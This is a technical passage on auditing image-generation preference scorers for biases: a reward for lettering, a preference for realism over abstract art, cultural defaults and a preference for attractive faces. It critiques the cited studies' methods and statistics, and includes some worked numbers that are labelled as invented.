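After training FLUX.2-dev with a preference scorer and checklists, Ban and colleagues examined 205 of its failures and found that garbled or unrequested text was one of two recurring problems. One picture, for example, showed a napkin with strings of nonsense letters on it. The scorer may reward the look of lettering, or training may have damaged the generator's ability to render text. The result doesn't show that the scorer rewards text that matches the prompt, because these letters weren't the prompt's words.

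### The four-label test

To separate these explanations, the auditor adds four labels to copies of the same picture. The labels have the same size, position, colours and font, and the prompt stays the same. These scores are invented, for a picture of an empty beach and the prompt "a dog on a beach":

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 20.0 |
| Blank | 19.4 |
| Scrambled letters: "n qbt ba n ornpu" | 19.3 |
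| Unrelated words: "a pen in a purse" | 19.1 |
| The prompt's words: "a dog on a beach" | 20.5 |

The blank label shows the effect of covering part of the picture, which here lowers the score by 0.6 points. The label with the prompt's words scores 0.5 points higher than the unlabelled picture but 1.1 points higher than the blank label, so comparing it only with the unlabelled picture would hide more than half of the words' effect.

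Scrambled letters control for the appearance of writing because they add edges and make the picture look more like a poster, but don't spell anything. The letter shift from *TikZero* works well here because it preserves the length of each word. The copy with the prompt's words scores 1.2 points higher than the copy with scrambled words. On PickScore's scale, this difference predicts that 77% of raters would prefer the copy with the prompt's words.

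The label with unrelated words, "a pen in a purse", tests whether the scorer rewards any readable text. In this example it scores lowest, perhaps because it introduces things that aren't in the prompt. The 1.4-point gap between the two readable labels may combine a reward for matching words with a penalty for mismatched ones, so the auditor should also report the gap from the scrambled label.

One of the readable labels may also look better than the other. To check, the auditor can score both images with the prompt "a pen in a purse" as well, then average the matching label's lead over the two prompts, as in the bicycle example. To test whether the effect can reverse a ranking, the auditor also paints a dog into an unlabelled copy. If the empty beach with the printed prompt outscores the beach with the dog, the text has reversed the correct ranking.

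The labels must remain legible after the scorer shrinks the picture. If it shrinks a picture from 1,024 pixels wide to 224, letters 40 pixels tall become about 9 pixels tall. Testing several text sizes shows how the effect changes with size. Placing the words on a sign or a shirt shows whether the effect extends to text that belongs in the scene.

The photographs from *SCAM* already provide half of this test. One shows a clock beside the handwritten word "taxi", and another version has the word painted over. For the prompt "taxi", the first has the matching label and the second has the blank one. An auditor could score such pairs with PickScore or HPSv3 without making any images, though the results may not carry over to generated pictures.

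### Prompts that ask for text

If the prompt is "a shop sign that says OPEN LATE", a scorer should reward those two words when they appear on the sign. Auditors should therefore put prompts that request text in a separate analysis. They can still test these prompts for the bias by printing the rest of the prompt, "a shop sign", on a picture without a sign, which shouldn't raise the score.

To measure the requested text itself, a program can read the picture and compare the result with the requested string. *VISTAR* (2025) bases part of its text score on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. When Ban and colleagues trained the generator Ideogram 4, they combined three measures:

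text score = 0.5 × exact match + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × share of words found

Suppose the sign reads "OPEN LATF". The text isn't an exact match, one of the two words is correct, and one wrong character out of nine gives a similarity of about 0.89. The score is 0.3 × 0.89 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.37. The model that transcribes the image doesn't receive the prompt, which makes it less likely to correct "LATF" to the expected word. This measure excludes prompts that request no text, because their images would wrongly score zero.

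This formula has little or no penalty for extra text, so an image with "OPEN LATE" printed twenty times could still get the full score. The auditor needs a separate count of unrequested words, which can also be used for prompts that don't ask for text.

Human ratings can show whether the automatic text score is reliable. *TypeScore* (2024) asks raters to judge the wording separately from the style of the picture. They rank pictures with missing or unreadable text last, and the rest by how few errors they contain. If two pictures have the same number of errors, raters treat mistakes in individual letters as less serious than missing, repeated or misplaced words.

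## Testing artistic style and deliberately unattractive images

In existing image collections, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scores recognizable scenes and people well above abstract art. In tests on pairs of pictures, HPSv3 usually scores a conventionally attractive picture above an ugly or sad one, even when the prompt asks for ugliness or sadness. Pairs give better evidence of the cause than existing collections, which show what a scorer selects but seldom why.

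### An audit of existing collections

Taylor and colleagues tested the LAION predictor on three image collections that were already labeled. The Metropolitan Museum of Art records the department, medium and artist of 249,351 images. WikiArt, an online encyclopedia, gives the genre, style and artist of 81,444 images, mostly of works by Western painters from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. The third collection, LAION-Aesthetics, has about 1.2 billion web images with captions and the predictor's scores.

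An image passed if it scored at least 6.5, a cutoff researchers often use to select images for fine-tuning. About 625,000 of the web images passed, or one in 1,900. The table shows some of the WikiArt results.

| Group | Median score | Images that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 5.97 | 539 of 4,602 |
| Portraits | 5.90 | 693 of 14,112 |
| Landscapes | 5.87 | 505 of 13,358 |
| Abstract paintings | 4.94 | 0 of 4,968 |
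| Impressionism | 5.89 | 646 of 13,060 |
| Realism | 5.87 | 634 of 10,733 |
| Cubism | 5.50 | 12 of 2,235 |
| Abstract Expressionism | 4.96 | 0 of 2,782 |
| Edouard Cortès | 7.09 | 208 of 214 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 6.94 | 168 of 170 |
| Pablo Picasso | 5.51 | 1 of 762 |
| Salvador Dalí | 5.17 | 0 of 479 |

These groups overlap, so the causes are hard to separate. Cortès and Blanchard both painted city streets. If WikiArt labels all their pictures as cityscapes, they account for 376 of the 539 cityscapes that passed. Without them, the pass rate for cityscapes would be 3.9%, almost the same as the 3.8% for landscapes.

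Taylor and colleagues' results only partly support their suggestion that the predictor measures photorealism. Impressionist paintings score as high as Realist ones, and the museum's European paintings have a higher median (5.73) than its photographs (5.40). Dalí painted impossible scenes in a precise, realistic technique, and his median is lower than Picasso's. A preference for familiar subjects, such as streets, scenery and faces, fits these numbers better.

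The cutoff also exaggerates the differences between styles. The medians for Realism and Abstract Expressionism are 0.91 points apart, but so few images of any kind reach 6.5 that this gap excludes every Abstract Expressionist work. According to *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022), the team behind the first version of Stable Diffusion used a cutoff of 5. More than half of the Cubist paintings, the Picassos and the Dalís would have passed at that level, as would nearly half of the Abstract Expressionist works.

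### Paintings and photographs of objects

Only 177 of the museum's images passed. None came from the departments of Egyptian, Islamic or ancient West Asian art, or from the department covering Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Most of the 177 were oil paintings (72), Japanese woodblock prints (60) or watercolours (26). Hokusai and Hiroshige, two Japanese artists known for landscape prints, made 55 of them.

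Taylor and colleagues interpret this as an "imperial gaze", a tendency to judge art by white, Western tastes. But the departments also differ in the kinds of works they hold. Many of the Egyptian and African works are objects, such as statues and vessels, which the museum has to photograph. European objects score almost as low.

| Department | Images | At least 6 | At least 6.5 | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
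| European Paintings | 2,289 | 483 | 35 | 5.73 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 1,240 | 60 | 4.93 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 12 | 1 | 4.72 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 0 | 4.71 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 3 | 0 | 4.65 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 15 | 0 | 4.56 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 7 | 0 | 4.29 |

If the African, Egyptian and Islamic departments had the same pass rate as European sculpture and decorative arts, we would expect fewer than one of their 32,514 images to pass. The fact that none passed is therefore not evidence that culture matters. At the lower cutoff of 6, Islamic art passes more than three times as often as European sculpture and decorative arts. Greek and Roman art, which is central to the Western tradition, has the lowest median score.

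The museum data therefore suggest that the predictor gives higher scores to paintings and prints than to photographs of objects, but they can't show whether it is also biased towards Western culture. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative art may explain part of the result. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor could compare the scores of similar works from different cultures, such as Persian and European book paintings, or African and European carvings photographed against the same background.

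Filtering with this predictor at the cutoff of 5 used for Stable Diffusion would remove more than half of the images in each of the museum's object departments, including European sculpture.

### What caption words can show

For the web images, Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of images that passed with those of the whole collection. They used pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI = log (share of passing images with the word in their caption / share of all images with it)

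A PMI of zero means the word is equally common in both groups, and a positive value means it is more common among the images that passed. "Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of the identity terms tested. Terms for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were also over-represented, while terms for men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims were under-represented.

PMI doesn't show how many images are involved. The terms for white and for Latino people both had a PMI of −0.95, but the first appeared in 9,617 passing captions and the second in only 26. "Gay" appeared in 102, "transgender" in nine and "nonbinary" in none.

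Caption words are also a poor guide to what an image shows. The captions come from the alternative text that websites attach to images. Buschek and Thorp point out in *Models All The Way Down* that site owners often write this text for search engines. A caption such as "men's running shoes" may belong to a picture that shows only shoes. In many of the 9,617 captions with "white", the word probably describes a colour, not a person.

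Differences between websites could produce the same pattern. Sites where artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px, are among the main sources of passing images, while shops and stock-photo sites dominate the full collection. If artists use the word "woman" in titles more often than shops do in product names, the word will be over-represented in the captions of passing images even if showing a woman doesn't affect an image's score. Comparing captions within one website would reduce this problem, but a direct test of gender needs matched images like those Abdel Magid and colleagues used.

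The collection also contains only images that scored at least 4.5, about half of the 2.37 billion that LAION scored, so the caption results don't cover images that scored lower.

### How LAION built the predictor

Taylor and colleagues also used public documents, code and a video to reconstruct how the predictor was made. Christoph Schuhmann, a schoolteacher who founded the non-profit LAION, developed it to predict how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Some of the more complex models he tried had slightly lower errors, but he chose a linear model because its rankings of web images looked best to him and his colleagues.

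The training data came from three sets of ratings:

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Kind of image | Photographs | Generated pictures | Web images, to cover lettering |
| Raters | Users of a photography contest site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |
| Average ratings per image | 210 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

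All the AVA photographs and ratings come from one English-language site, dpchallenge.com. Of its 50 most active reviewers, 41 gave a location, and Buschek and Thorp found that 95% of those were in the United States, Canada or Europe. In the Simulacra set, 50 people supplied 87.4% of the ratings. The typical image in that set and in LAION-Logos was rated by only one person.

LAION-Logos has only one sentence of public documentation, and Taylor and colleagues located it only through an unlisted video they found on LAION's Discord server. Its size is also uncertain, since Schuhmann gives 15,000 images and Taylor and colleagues count 26,730.

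AVA voters also judged each photograph against the theme of a contest, so a 6 in a contest about fear doesn't mean the same as a 6 in a contest about skies. The AVA paper reports that photographs in contests with negative themes tended to get lower scores. The predictor was trained on average ratings without the themes, so it could have learned to give gloomy pictures lower scores even when they suited their contest.

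### Prompts that ask for ugliness or sadness

*Position* tests scorers that, unlike the LAION predictor, use the prompt, so they could reward a gloomy picture when the user asks for one. The researchers had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions so that each asked for two to four qualities that raters usually dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or negative emotion. Image generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten version.

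Each scorer rated both pictures against the rewritten prompt. A scorer counted as correct if it gave the higher score to the picture that a large vision-language model judged to be the better match for this prompt. The vision-language model's judgments agreed well with people's.

In a second test, the researchers generated pictures that expressed happiness and edited them to show anger, fear or sadness, trying to leave everything else unchanged. The scorer then chose between the two versions, given a prompt that described the negative emotion. Random choices would be right half the time in both tests.

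| Scorer | Rewritten prompts | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| CLIP | 91.3% | – | – | – |
| PickScore | 85.1% | – | – | – |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| MPS | 70.6% | – | – | – |
| HPSv2.1 (HPSv2 for emotions) | 56.5% | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3 did worse than chance in every column. When the prompt specified anger, it scored the happy picture higher 81% of the time. PickScore did much better on the rewritten prompts, so training on human preferences doesn't always make a scorer override this kind of request.

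CLIP and BLIP, which have no preference training, had the best results on the rewritten prompts. *Position* takes this as evidence that preference training causes the errors, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Judging by the paper's other statistics, the picture made from the rewritten prompt was the right answer in roughly 90% or more of the pairs, so a scorer that always chose it would do about as well as CLIP. The CLIP model tested is also smaller than the one PickScore and HPSv2.1 started from, and HPSv3 has a different base model.

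The emotion test is better controlled, but the happy picture was always the original and the other was always an edit, so HPSv3 may partly be penalizing damage from editing. Smiling may also make people look more attractive, and Mannering and colleagues found that some scorers favour attractive faces. Editing sad pictures to look happy would show how much of the effect comes from the editing.

The blurred and badly exposed photographs discussed earlier are part of a larger set in *Position* of 2,928 AVA photographs that appeared to have deliberate flaws. Across the whole set, HPSv3 scored the clean generated picture an average of 5.90 points higher than the photograph, although the prompt asked for the flaw. The gap was 13.2 points for photographs that imitated damaged analogue film or video. Here too, the two pictures in each pair differ in more than the flaw.

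The low scores for famous art are weaker evidence, because the paintings and the generated pictures they are compared with had different prompts, and scores for different prompts are not comparable. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while attractive generated pictures often score between 10 and 15. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would rank tenth of 12 on a leaderboard of image generators.

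Training can also push a generator towards photorealism even when the prompt explicitly asks for a cartoon, as Ban and colleagues observed. They added a penalty based on comparing each picture with the one the original generator made for the same prompt, because one picture alone doesn't show whether training has changed the style.

### Unstated cultural expectations

Some expectations about a picture depend on culture and aren't stated in the prompt. For example, a picture of a Hindu wedding should usually include a sacred fire. In *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) collected 983 prompts about family life, religion, greetings and similar subjects in ten countries. Four generators produced 3,637 pictures, and three people from the relevant country rated each one.

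Existing scorers agreed only weakly with these raters. UnifiedReward had the highest rank correlation, 0.31, with ratings of how well a picture matched its prompt, including unstated expectations. HPSv2 and CLIPScore did worse. Two human raters correlated at only 0.38, so the ratings themselves vary a lot.

*Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (Chang and Chen, 2026) turned this collection into 3,323 pairs of pictures for the same prompt, leaving out pairs with similar human ratings. CLIPScore gave the higher score to the picture that raters preferred in 52.6% of pairs, PickScore in 68.0% and VQAScore in 76.8%. The paper's own scorer, trained on part of the same collection, did so in 83.5%.

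These results show that scorers miss cultural details, but not that they favour Western ones. Showing a Western bias would require separate results for each country, or pairs in which one picture follows a local custom and the other a Western one. The two pictures in a pair also tend to come from different generators, so a scorer could often choose correctly by recognizing the better generator.

Raters' preferences also depend on their task. In these ratings, overall scores correlated more strongly with faithfulness to the prompt (0.68) than with image quality (0.45), although quality often dominates when people compare two images side by side. Nayak and colleagues had raters assess faithfulness first and explain any faults, which may have led raters to give faithfulness more weight.

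### Average taste or the user's request

The main argument for scoring by average taste is that most prompts specify little about style. Someone who types "a dog" probably wants a clear picture of a pleasant-looking dog, and blur or bad lighting would usually be a mistake. HPSv3 was also designed to predict what raters prefer in general. *Position* accepts that a system may use general taste as its default and that a scorer following it isn't malfunctioning.

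The disagreement is about prompts that explicitly ask for something other than the default. *Position* argues that a user who requests a grainy or frightening picture has rejected that default, and that only one of its 12 aesthetic dimensions, clarity, could be considered purely technical. It also warns of "reversed alignment", in which users gradually adapt to the model's preferences. HPSv3's training data contain little evidence of minority tastes because annotators first had to show 80% agreement with professional artists, and the developers then discarded pairs on which annotators disagreed.

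Taylor and colleagues go further and oppose even a better universal measure of beauty. They would instead score specific properties, such as photorealism, and let users decide which ones they want. They also point out that a high score can harm the person who made the image. Images that pass the cutoff for training data often come from independent artists, who then compete with generators trained partly on their work.

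People disagree about which culture a picture should show when the prompt names none. Most participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025) objected to generators that produce Western scenes in this case. Some accepted that an ambiguous prompt needs a default but objected to it always being Western, and participants suggested showing pictures from several cultures. Best-of-n selection with one scorer can't do this because it keeps only the top-scoring picture.

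A scorer could largely satisfy both sides by using average taste only where the prompt leaves the choice open. By that standard, HPSv3's preference for a cheerful picture is acceptable when the prompt is "a woman on a train" but is a bias when the prompt is "an angry woman on a train".

### Separating dislike from a failure to recognize

A scorer may give an abstract painting a low score because it penalizes abstract art or because it fails to detect that the painting matches the prompt. *Position* tries to rule out the second explanation with BLIP, which gave the 10,000 paintings an average match score of 0.996 with their own captions and 0.086 with shuffled ones. But these scores don't show that HPSv3 can detect the same matches. BLIP could also have matched the captions by recognizing a boat or a tree without identifying the style.

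A better test uses two paintings of the same harbour, one realistic and one abstract, and two prompts, "a realistic painting of a harbour" and "an abstract painting of a harbour". People should first confirm that each painting fits its prompt. If L_r is the realistic painting's lead with the first prompt and L_a is its lead with the second, then

preference for realism = ½ (L_r + L_a)

response to the requested style = ½ (L_r − L_a)

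These results for three scorers are invented:

| Scorer | L_r | L_a | Preference for realism | Response to the requested style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Scorers A and B both give the realistic painting a higher score when the prompt specifies an abstract one. Scorer A's scores depend on the requested style, but realism affects them four times as much. Scorer B's scores don't depend on the requested style, so reducing its bias toward realism would not make it follow the prompt. A test that used only the abstract prompt would not distinguish these two failures.

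A third prompt, "a painting of a harbour", shows which style the scorer favours by default. Using the same prompt, the auditor should also compare the abstract harbour with abstract paintings of other subjects. If the harbour doesn't usually score higher, the scorer may not recognize what the abstract painting shows.

The LAION predictor ignores the prompt, so its score cannot change with the requested style, and it needs a different test. An auditor can train a simple classifier to identify a painting's style from the CLIP image vector that the predictor uses. If the classifier succeeds on new paintings, the vector contains enough information to distinguish the styles, so a lack of that information does not explain the predictor's low scores for abstract art.

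## Testing for attractive faces

PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 tend to score portraits higher when the face is more attractive. People also tend to rank these portraits higher, even when told to judge only image quality. Most of the evidence comes from Mannering and colleagues, who tested human raters, scorers and a simulated leaderboard. The cause is less certain, because the faces labelled attractive in their data also tend to be young and feminine, and may come from better photographs.

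### How people ranked faces

Mannering and colleagues used 400 portraits. Half were photographs of celebrities from the CelebA-HQ dataset, and the rest came from a generator trained to imitate it. The researchers told all 47 participants that every portrait was AI-generated. Each participant ranked the portraits within 20 sets of four, using either "image fidelity/quality" or "aesthetic preference" as the criterion, then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

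The main analysis compares only the two photographs in each set, so the generator's mistakes can't affect it. For each participant, the researchers subtracted the lower-ranked photograph's attractiveness rating from the higher-ranked one's and averaged the differences. For example, if the higher-ranked photograph was rated 70 and the lower-ranked one 50 in one set, and 55 and 60 in another, the differences would be 20 and -5, and the average would be 7.5.

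These averages tended to be above zero under both instructions (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetic preference) and were larger for aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). The evidence for that difference is fairly weak, because the test was one-sided and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.056. Participants also ranked trustworthy-looking faces higher, though the evidence was weaker, and familiarity made no significant difference.

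The study reports p-values but not how large the attractiveness gaps were. Participants rated the faces after ranking them, as Mannering and colleagues acknowledge, so someone who had just put a face first may have rated it more attractive to be consistent. Ratings from a separate group would remove this problem.

### Editing forty facial attributes

Mannering and colleagues tested the scorers on the 16,000 edited portraits described earlier, using the same prompt, "a photo of a face", for all of them. The table gives the correlation between the strength of an edit and the score.

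| Scorer | "Attractive" | Strongest other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49, bushy eyebrows 0.48 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young 0.56, oval face 0.55, arched eyebrows 0.52 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45, bushy eyebrows 0.38 |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46, double chin −0.35 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes −0.39, wearing necklace −0.34, bushy eyebrows 0.32 |
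| CLIP | Not in the top five | Heavy makeup −0.33, bushy eyebrows 0.33, wearing lipstick −0.31 |
| LAION predictor | Not in the top five | Blond hair 0.37, pointy nose 0.35, wearing earrings 0.34 |

"Attractive" had the strongest correlation with the scores of four of the five preference scorers and ranked fourth for ImageReward. Each correlation comes from 400 images based on 100 portraits, so the margin of error is at least 0.05 to 0.09. That makes first place uncertain for HPSv3 and for MPS, where "attractive" and "pointy nose" tie to two decimal places.

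Mannering and colleagues use CLIP and the LAION predictor as controls without preference training, and suggest that the pattern comes from preference training. The LAION predictor is a poor control because it was also trained on human ratings, though of single images. If training on human ratings always made a scorer favour attractive faces, this predictor should show the pattern too.

One example from the same study gives some idea of how much attractiveness affects scores, which a correlation doesn't show. The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator from 2022, to make an attractive face with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth. They then had GPT-Image-2, released in 2026, turn a blurred copy into an unattractive face without obvious faults. With the prompt "a photo of a face", PickScore gave the attractive face 20.52 and the unattractive one 20.03, which predicts that 62% of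 raters would choose the attractive face. HPSv2.1 gave them 0.30 and 0.26, which, converted as before, predicts about 98%. This is a single pair, chosen as an illustration, so the typical effect may be much smaller.

Noise optimization also raised predicted attractiveness when the prompt asked for an unattractive face. Mannering and colleagues used PixArt-α with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimized the noise to increase the images' HPSv2.1 score. Average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

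The relationship is weaker in ordinary generated portraits than in the edited ones. The researchers had used five generators to make portraits for testing a method of removing the bias, and they scored these portraits too. Across the generators, the correlation between predicted attractiveness and the scores from PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 ranged from 0.07 to 0.35.

### Why captions can hide the effect

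The correlation with attractiveness stayed positive for these four scorers under all four captioning strategies. It was usually smaller with the model-written captions, which removed ImageReward's preference.

A smaller correlation doesn't necessarily mean a smaller bias. With model-written captions, each edited copy has its own prompt, and scores under different prompts are not comparable. Suppose the attractiveness edits spread the scores by 0.3 points (one standard deviation) and other differences between the portraits spread them by 0.4. The correlation is then

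0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.60

If the varying captions add another 0.5 points of unrelated spread, it falls to

0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.4² + 0.5²) = 0.42

The scorer's response to attractiveness is the same in both cases. Detailed captions could also reduce the real effect, because the scorer may reward a round face or grey hair when the caption mentions it. To separate the two explanations, an auditor can have the model caption only the unedited portrait and use that caption for every edited copy.

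### What an "attractive" edit changes

An edit towards "attractive" changes whatever tends to distinguish faces that have this label from faces that don't. The editing method comes from Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021), in *Diffusion Autoencoders*. A linear classifier learns to predict a label from a portrait's latent representation z, and its weights w serve as the direction of the edit:

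edited z = z + s × w

Here s is the strength. If the faces labelled attractive are also younger on average, w can include changes that make a face look younger. *Hierarchical Diffusion Autoencoders and Disentangled Image Manipulation* (2023) gives examples in which making a face "old" also adds glasses, and giving it "arched eyebrows" also makes it more feminine.

The "attractive" label is closely tied to age and gender. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) studied 202,599 celebrity images from CelebA, the larger collection behind CelebA-HQ. It grouped attributes that tend to occur together and assigned each image to the group it fitted best. In a group combining youth, makeup, jewellery and smiling, the estimated chance of being labelled "attractive" was 74.7% for women and 28.4% for men. In a group combining signs of ageing, facial hair and a heavier build, it was 5.9%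 for women and 9.9% for men.

The label is also highly subjective. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two people independently labelled 1,000 of the images and disagreed about "attractive" on 377.

Because the label "attractive" combines several traits, editing for it could raise the score most even if the scorer had no response to beauty as a whole. Suppose a scorer rewards only youth and slimness, adding 0.1 points for each unit of either. An edit for youth that adds one unit of youth and 0.2 of slimness raises the score by 0.12 points. An edit for attractiveness that adds 0.8 units of each raises it by 0.16.

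Youth alone probably can't explain the results for HPSv2.1. Its score has a correlation of 0.68 with "attractive", but "young" is not among its five strongest attributes, so the correlation for "young" can't exceed the fifth attribute's 0.41. A simple preference for feminine faces doesn't fit well either, because makeup and lipstick are missing from the top five for MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, and bushy eyebrows raise the scores of HPSv2.1 and HPSv3. PickScore's response is harder to separate from age and gender, because "young" (0.56) and "wearing lipstick" (0.51) both correlate strongly with its score. The edits therefore support the claim that these four scorers favour a conventional celebrity look, but don't show how much each trait contributes.

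An auditor can remove some of the overlap before editing. If a and y are the directions for "attractive" and "young", both scaled to length one, then

a′ = a − (a · y) y

is the part of the attractiveness direction that doesn't run along the youth direction. To take out gender as well, the auditor has to remove the overlap with both directions together. People should then rate the edited copies for attractiveness, age and gender, because the calculation can only remove what the classifiers captured.

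Automatic measures of attractiveness are a poor substitute for these ratings. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) used three such measures to score faces from 27 generators. Men scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than women on one measure, but women scored 0.45 and 0.92 higher on the other two. The measures' correlations with human ratings were only 0.48 to 0.61. The rise from 0.15 to 0.87 under noise optimization is also less precise than it looks, because it was measured with a model trained on CelebA's labels.

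### Real photographs

Edited faces may also mislead because a scorer's response to synthetic faces can disappear or reverse on photographs, as Xu found. Mannering and colleagues therefore also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the preference scorer with the most such photographs in its training data. The correlation between its scores and attractiveness was 0.35 on both datasets, CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500.

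If half of the CelebA-HQ photographs are labeled "attractive" and the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.35 means that HPSv3 scores the face labeled attractive higher than the other face in about 70% of random pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

*SCUT-FBP5500* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2018) has finer labels, from 60 volunteers aged 18 to 27 who rated 5,500 faces from 1 to 5. The volunteers rated the faces of Asian women, Asian men, white women and white men separately, so a 4 in one group may not mean the same as a 4 in another. A correlation calculated within each group would be safer than one across all four. The faces range in age from 15 to 60, so age could explain a correlation here too.

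Mannering and colleagues then used a regression to find which CelebA-HQ labels best predict HPSv3's score. The method, called LASSO, chooses weights βⱼ for the labels by minimizing

average squared error / 2 + λ × Σ|βⱼ|

As λ increases, the penalty forces more weights to zero. The weight for "attractive" stayed nonzero until λ reached 0.63, while the weights for the next two labels, "wearing hat" and "oval face", stayed nonzero only until 0.25.

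This result mostly repeats the correlation, so it adds little independent support. When the labels are standardized, the last one left in the model as λ increases is always the one with the strongest simple correlation with the score. The λ at which it drops out equals that correlation times the standard deviation of the scores, so a λ of 0.63 and a correlation of 0.35 imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Photographs labelled attractive would then score about 1.3 points higher on average, again assuming an even split. These figures assume the common form of LASSO shown above and would differ if the software scaled the error differently. Age may still affect the score even though "young" is not among the top five labels, because LASSO often drops one of two overlapping predictors.

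Using photographs rules out damage from editing, but it doesn't make image quality constant, as Mannering and colleagues assume. None of the photographs in their user study had CelebA's "blurry" label, which excludes only obvious blur. Photographic conditions can change how attractive the same person looks:

- Mizukoshi, Hamanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Face image resolution and perceived attractiveness*, showed 48 people sharp and pixelated versions of 180 portraits. The sharp versions received slightly higher ratings, mainly for faces that people already found attractive.
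- For *The Influence of Different Light Angles During Standardized Patient Photographic Assessment*, 27 people rated photographs of 51 faces lit from different angles. The faces looked less attractive with the light at 60 degrees than with it straight ahead.

A better photograph could therefore raise both the attractiveness rating and HPSv3's score, even if the face itself had no effect on the score. The same objection applies to the user study. The differences in photography behind these two effects may be larger or smaller than those in the celebrity portraits, so photo quality could explain some of the 0.35, but we can't tell how much.

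A set of uniformly photographed faces would be a better test. The American Multiracial Face Database, for example, has 109 portraits with neutral expressions, similar image quality and published attractiveness ratings. If HPSv3's correlation stayed near 0.35 on these portraits, photographic quality would be an unlikely cause of it.

### The leaderboard simulation

Mannering and colleagues also used the participants' rankings to simulate an Elo leaderboard with two competitors, one represented by photographs and the other by generated faces. Both started at 1,500 points, and each comparison moved points from the loser to the winner. An Elo lead corresponds to an expected share of wins:

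share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

In one simulation, the faces in the photographs were less attractive than the generated ones, with an average attractiveness rating of 34.1 against 67.9. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. In the reverse simulation, the faces in the photographs were more attractive, with an average of 63.5 against 53.7. The photographs finished about 12 points ahead, which corresponds to winning 52% of comparisons.

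These two results are not a fair comparison, because the attractiveness gap was 33.8 points in the first simulation and only 9.8 in the second. A straight line through both gives about 3 Elo points for each point of attractiveness. On that line, the generated faces would lead by about 19 Elo points if attractiveness were equal, and the photographs would lead by about 86 if their faces were 33.8 points more attractive. Two results are too few to establish a line, but the researchers' simulations at other gaps show the same upward trend. Attractiveness therefore seems to matter more than whether the image is real, even after allowing for the unequal gaps.

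The size of the effect is much less certain. The researchers selected images using ratings from the same people who ranked them. If participants rated a face higher because they had just ranked it first, selecting highly rated faces would also favor faces that had won. The reported standard error of 0.6 points covers only the random order of the matches in 10,000 simulations, which all reuse the same rankings. The 47 participants made 940 rankings. Even if these were independent, a 52% share of wins would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the photographs' lead could be due to chance.

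Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as evidence of a possible weakness, not as a measurement of distortion on any existing leaderboard. Such distortion would occur only if some generators produced more attractive faces than others, and they do. Alvero and colleagues had 550 people rate the attractiveness of portraits from 1 to 7. Faces from all 23 generators were rated higher on average than photographs, by 0.34 to 2.06 points, even though the prompts never mentioned appearance. But many leaderboard prompts ask for something other than a portrait, which would reduce any advantage from attractive faces.

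### Halo effect or stated preference

Mannering and colleagues attribute the raters' behaviour to the halo effect, the tendency to assume that attractive people have other good qualities. On this account, raters judge an image to be better because the face in it is attractive. *What is beautiful is still good* (Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the halo effect using photographs of the same people before and after a beauty filter. Viewers rated the people as more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy in the filtered photographs.

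Similarly, Philip Kortum and Marc Sullivan found that viewers who liked a video's content were less likely to notice differences in picture quality (*Video quality less important when you're enjoying what you're watching*, 2010).

A simpler explanation is that raters preferred attractive faces. Kirstain and colleagues asked Pick-a-Pic's users which image they preferred, so choosing an image for its attractive face was a valid answer rather than a mistake about image quality. PickScore should then learn to favour such faces, because it is meant to predict those choices.

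Participants given the fidelity instruction still favoured attractive faces, which is the best evidence that this simpler explanation is incomplete. But they were asked about "image fidelity/quality", and some may have understood "quality" to include how pleasant the picture looks. The two explanations can also both be true, with preference adding to a halo effect when the question is about taste.

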